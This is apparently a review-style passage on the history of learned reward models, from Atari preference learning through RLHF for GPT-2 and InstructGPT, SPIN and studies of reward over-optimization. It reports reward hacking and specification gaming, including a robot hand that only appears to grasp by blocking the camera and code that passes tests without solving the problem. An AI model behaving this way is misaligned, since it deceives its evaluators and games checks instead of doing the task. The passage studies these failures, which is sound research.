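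A reward model that works for the agent it was trained with can fail for a new one. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained new agents on frozen reward models for a simulated running robot. When the original agent trained for longer between rounds of comparisons, it ran better, but the new agents ran worse, probably because most of the comparisons then showed good running and the reward model was a poor guide for an untrained agent. In a much simpler two-room environment, averaging five reward models prevented these failures. Ibarz and colleagues had dropped the averaging used in 2017, which may have made their reward models easier to exploit. However, McKinney and colleagues caution that the failures in Atari may have a different cause.

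### Human annotators

The team also trained agents on comparisons made by contractors, using demonstrations but no automatic labels. In most games, these agents did about as well as agents trained with the simulated annotator. They did better only in Beamrider, probably because the contractors favored behavior that leads to points later. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, where the predicted rewards also failed to match the true score.

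One cause was that the annotators rewarded something other than points. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not deduct points for that. The agent became passive, which helped it stay alive but not reach the key. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring. The agent could then benefit from deliberately missing a ball, because the game restarted with one that was easy to hit.

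Annotators also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues had expected this to give people an advantage over the simulated annotator, but it created what they called "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating the same behavior without making progress. Demonstrations gave more consistent guidance because they show the whole route.

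Annotator mistakes explain part of the gap. The annotators got between 5 and 10 percent of their comparisons wrong. When the team added errors to the simulated annotator's answers at this rate, it made little difference in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because so few comparisons there involve any points. If only 5 pairs in 100 do, and an annotator wrongly picks a winner in 5 to 10 of the others, there are at least as many misleading labels as useful ones.

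The results are mixed on whether people give this kind of feedback well. One NeurIPS reviewer worried that they might be bad at it, which would make the method less useful. In Enduro, the reward model trained on human comparisons matched the true score well. But where annotators consistently favored the wrong thing, online feedback could not correct it, because each new batch of comparisons contained the same bias. Ibarz and colleagues describe the Pong and Breakout results as misaligned reward models and do not count them as reward hacking. Still, an agent that drops the ball to get an easy hit is earning reward in a way nobody intended, and it learned to do so while people were still judging its play.

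An agent can also mislead the annotator directly. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a robot hand from the 2017 work that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the human evaluator to be grasping it. More comparisons filmed from the same angle would have reinforced the behavior.

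## From Atari to language models, late 2018 to 2026

Four days after Ibarz and colleagues submitted the Atari paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed using learned rewards for tasks beyond games, such as software engineering or running a business. Jan Leike and Shane Legg worked on both papers.

### A plan for tasks that are hard to judge

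Leike and colleagues' plan keeps the two parts of the Atari system: a reward model that learns what the user wants, and reinforcement learning that works out how to achieve it. They stated two assumptions behind the plan, that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it.

Some outcomes are hard to judge too. Training an agent to write fantasy novels would require somebody to read every novel it wrote. Leike and colleagues suggested training simpler agents to help the user judge, for example by summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and following how the characters develop. The user would train each helper with its own reward model. They called this recursive reward modeling, and left open whether the helpers' mistakes would grow or shrink from one stage to the next.

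Leike and colleagues listed the Atari results among a few signs that designers can keep agents from exploiting a learned reward, but they also reprinted the plot of agents exploiting frozen reward models. A better reward model would prevent this in principle, but they considered it an open question whether it would in practice, and called this "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

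In Atari, online feedback had corrected errors in the reward model only after the agent had started to exploit them. This delay is harmless in a game, but a cooking robot that tries poisonous ingredients does harm before anyone can give it negative feedback. Leike and colleagues therefore wanted reward models that are accurate even in situations the agent has never visited. The failures on frozen reward models suggest that this is hard even in Atari.

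### From joystick moves to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to text. The OpenAI team included Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei, who had worked on the Atari paper. The policy was GPT-2, a language model. A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The text so far is the situation, and the next token is the action.

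GPT-2 could already write fluent English, so annotators had something worth comparing from the start, and demonstrations were less important than in Montezuma's Revenge. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarizer on human-written summaries first, annotators preferred the version without that step for 80 percent of Reddit posts and 74 percent of news articles.

Ziegler and colleagues also added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, an idea they took from earlier work on music and dialogue. The policy maximizes

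R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β · log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's output. The current policy gives the answer with probability π(y|x), and the starting model gives it with probability ρ(y|x). With β = 0.1, an answer that is now 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start has 0.1 × log 1,000, or 0.69, subtracted from its reward.

Without a penalty for departing from the starting model, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest predicted reward, however strange. In a test without the penalty, a model trained to write positive text produced strings such as "easily easily easily". When the penalty is added, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the predicted reward and β is the penalty's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.1 and the reward model overrates a bad answer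 by 0.69, that answer becomes about 1,000 times as likely as it should be. This hardly matters if the starting model would have given it once in a billion attempts.

The penalty offers less protection when the starting model already gives the bad answer fairly often. GPT-2 sometimes copied from the text it was summarizing, and training made it copy more often. The trained summarizers copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. Annotators still preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96 percent of cases for Reddit and 84 percent for news, possibly because they took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Contractors had caused a similar problem in Pong by rewarding the agent for hitting the ball, and in both cases new comparisons repeated the old bias.

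Online feedback improved the summaries. Annotators preferred the model trained with it to one trained only on comparisons of GPT-2's original output, for 64 percent of Reddit posts and 65 percent of news articles. Online feedback made no difference in two simpler tasks, writing positive text and vivid descriptions.

Even so, Ziegler and colleagues planned to stop using fully online feedback. A bug anywhere could break the whole training process, and by the time they identified a careless annotator, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. They proposed working in batches instead: collect comparisons, fit the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, then collect comparisons on the new policy. The policy would again train against a frozen reward model, which the Atari agents had exploited, but only for one round at a time.

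Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, switched to collecting human comparisons in batches. They also trained the policy on human-written summaries before using the comparisons. People preferred the summaries from their model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation.

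Stiennon and colleagues then measured how far a policy can safely train on one frozen reward model. They trained several policies with different penalty strengths and asked people to judge the summaries. A little training improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually the reward model tended to score higher the summaries that people liked less. They called this over-optimization and compared it with earlier findings from robotics, but did not mention the similar result in Atari.

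### InstructGPT and the 2018 protocol

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same approach to make GPT-3, a much larger language model, follow users' instructions. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. Training had three steps:

1. Contractors write answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
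2. Contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model trains on the rankings. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The policy trains to maximize the predicted reward, using a policy-gradient algorithm called PPO.

The Atari protocol also went from demonstrations to comparisons to reinforcement learning, but the details differ.

| | Atari, 2018 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
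|---|---|---|
| Policy before demonstrations | Untrained network | GPT-3, already trained on internet text |
| What annotators judge | Two clips of 25 steps | Four to nine whole answers |
| Reward model | Updated after every 100,000 agent steps | Fixed while the policy trains, and can be refitted between rounds |
| Role of demonstrations during reinforcement learning | The margin loss keeps training the policy to copy them | A penalty keeps the policy close to a model that imitates them |

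Ranking saves time because the contractor reads the prompt only once. Four ranked answers give 6 pairs for the reward model to train on, and nine give 36.

Judging whole answers also removes the loophole in Hero, where the agent earned reward for shots that missed. The reward model scores each InstructGPT answer once, when it is complete, so InstructGPT cannot earn reward for a promising beginning and then abandon the task. It can still learn to write answers that the reward model overrates.

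Both ways of using demonstrations, the margin loss and the penalty, can hold back a policy that has found something better than what the demonstrators did.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons. Even a version with 1.3 billion parameters did better than the original model with 175 billion. However, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, and open-ended writing has no true score to settle their disagreements.

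The Atari paper appears to have had limited direct influence on this work. Ouyang and colleagues cite it and the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as origins of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on a reward model fitted to human judgments. But they write that their method follows the papers on text by Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020). Ziegler and colleagues cite the Atari paper once, as an example of reward learning in relatively simple simulated environments, and Stiennon and colleagues cite it similarly.

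None of these citations credits the Atari paper with the order of the three steps. Starting with imitation was already common, and Ibarz and colleagues pointed out that the first published version of the Go program AlphaGo had done so. But the Atari paper and InstructGPT were directly connected through Jan Leike, who co-wrote the former and was one of the two team leads for the latter.

### Demonstrations as preferred examples

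Ibarz et al. (2018) assumed that demonstrations were better than the agent's early play and labeled them that way automatically, without asking anyone. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) built a training method, SPIN, on the same assumption in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. They credit self-play programs such as AlphaGo Zero in their discussion of related work but do not mention the Atari paper, so it does not appear to have influenced them.

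SPIN starts with a model that has already learned to imitate a set of answers. The model writes its own answer to each prompt, and training then teaches it to prefer the answer in the dataset. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(λ · log[p_new(y) / p_old(y)] − λ · log[p_new(y′) / p_old(y′)])

Here y is the answer in the dataset and y′ is the model's own. The model's probability of giving an answer was p_old before the round and is p_new now, and λ is a constant. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) turns a difference into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The change in an answer's probability takes the place of a reward, so SPIN needs no separate reward model. Suppose λ is 1 and training has made y twice as likely and y′ half as likely. The difference is log 2 + log 2, or 1.39, which gives a probability of 0.8 and a loss of 0.22.

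After each round, the improved model writes new answers and the process repeats. Chen and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 50,000 prompts. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and later gains shrank toward zero. Further training by plain imitation added less than one point.

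Chen and colleagues describe the preferred answers as human, but the dialogues in their dataset came from OpenAI's models. The experiment therefore shows one model catching up with another, and provides little evidence about learning from people.

SPIN also cannot take a model beyond its examples, because training can no longer improve the model once its answers are indistinguishable from those in the dataset. Some of the labels may be wrong even before that point, as they were in Breakout. Stiennon and colleagues' results suggest that wrong labels could be common in text, since their imitation-only model beat the human-written summary 43 percent of the time, and automatic labels would have marked the human-written summary as better in all of those pairs.

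Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, combined demonstrations with real comparisons, and they credit Ibarz and colleagues with being the first to combine the two kinds of feedback. In the Atari system, the demonstrations trained the policy directly and could work against the learned reward. Li, Zeng and colleagues instead used both kinds of data to train the reward model, and the policy learned only from that reward.

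Training alternates between training the policy on the current reward model and updating the reward model. Each update raises the reward for a demonstration and lowers it for the policy's latest answer, while also learning from a human comparison. Pairing the demonstration with the latest answer works like an automatic label that is always up to date.

Li and colleagues explain the advantage with a simplified model of RLHF, in which the demonstrations and the comparisons each produce a reward and the sum determines the policy. In an invented case with two possible answers, A and B, 80 of 100 demonstrations give A, so the odds are 4 to 1 in its favor. A wins one of 5 comparisons, so the odds there are 1 to 4. Adding the rewards multiplies the odds, so standard RLHF chooses A half the time, giving the 5 comparisons as much weight as the 100 demonstrations. The joint method pools the data and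 chooses A with probability (80 + 1) / (100 + 5), or 0.77.

This is sensible if every piece of data is equally reliable. It would not have helped in Enduro, where the comparisons were more reliable than the demonstrations. The method has a setting for how much weight demonstrations receive, but someone has to choose the value.

In experiments with models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the joint method outscored standard RLHF and SPIN, with scores from another reward model rather than from people. It also did best on standard benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 61,100 comparisons and 208,000 demonstrations. In simulated robot tasks, the joint method improved on a policy learned by imitation, but standard RLHF did not. The overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents the joint method as a bridge between learning from demonstrations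 and reinforcement learning.

### Over-optimization and repeated rounds

Later work on language models measured how quickly a frozen reward model stops being useful, and how much updating it helps.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a setup much like the simulated annotator in Atari. A "gold" reward model supplied the comparisons in place of people. A second reward model was trained on those comparisons, and a policy was trained to maximize the second model's reward. The gold model's scores then showed how good the policy really was.

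For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here R is the improvement over the starting policy, and d measures how far the policy has moved from it (the square root of the KL divergence). The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold reward rises until d is about 4.5, where the improvement is 1.8. It then falls, and when d reaches about 12.2 the policy is no better than at the start. This decline would not show up in the predicted reward, which usually keeps rising.

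*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger reward models and more comparisons can reduce overoptimization, and finds that combining several reward models also helps.

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that, like SPIN, train the policy directly on pairs of answers. The same curve fitted the results, with GPT-4's judgments used as a proxy for true quality. Discouraging long answers did not eliminate over-optimization and may have made it worse.

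*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) is the most direct test of updating the reward model. It again used a gold reward model, but repeated the process in rounds. Over-optimization shrank from round to round as the reward model came closer to the gold one, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and over-optimization never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was most reliable, although it limited how far the policy could improve. In Atari, by contrast, the agents that started fresh ran into trouble, but they received no further feedback, whereas here new comparisons followed each round.

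These results support a weaker version of the Atari conclusion, that updating the reward model reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. The two findings are compatible because Ibarz and colleagues were looking for agents whose true score collapsed and stayed low, while the later studies could detect much smaller losses. The Atari reward model also received new comparisons up to 500 times in one run, far more often than is practical when people judge long answers in batches.

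It is still hard to predict how many comparisons a reward model needs. The 2022 study varied the number but found no clear rule for its effect, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) leaves accurate laws of this kind to future work.

### Automatic checks

Developers now often train language models without a learned reward model when a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a calculation's result with the known answer or by running tests on code. Comparisons remain useful for qualities such as tone or clarity, which are hard to check this way.

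An automatic check avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but it can have gaps, like any other reward function written by hand. A model can write code that passes the tests without solving the general problem, a failure much like the one in CoastRunners.

In 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that comparisons can help to repair a hand-written reward. They also trained new policies on the repaired rewards, because McKinney and colleagues had found that learned rewards can fail when a new agent trains on them from scratch. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, the new policies came close to the best possible performance. But a glucose-monitoring policy performed worse when it trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during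 the repair.
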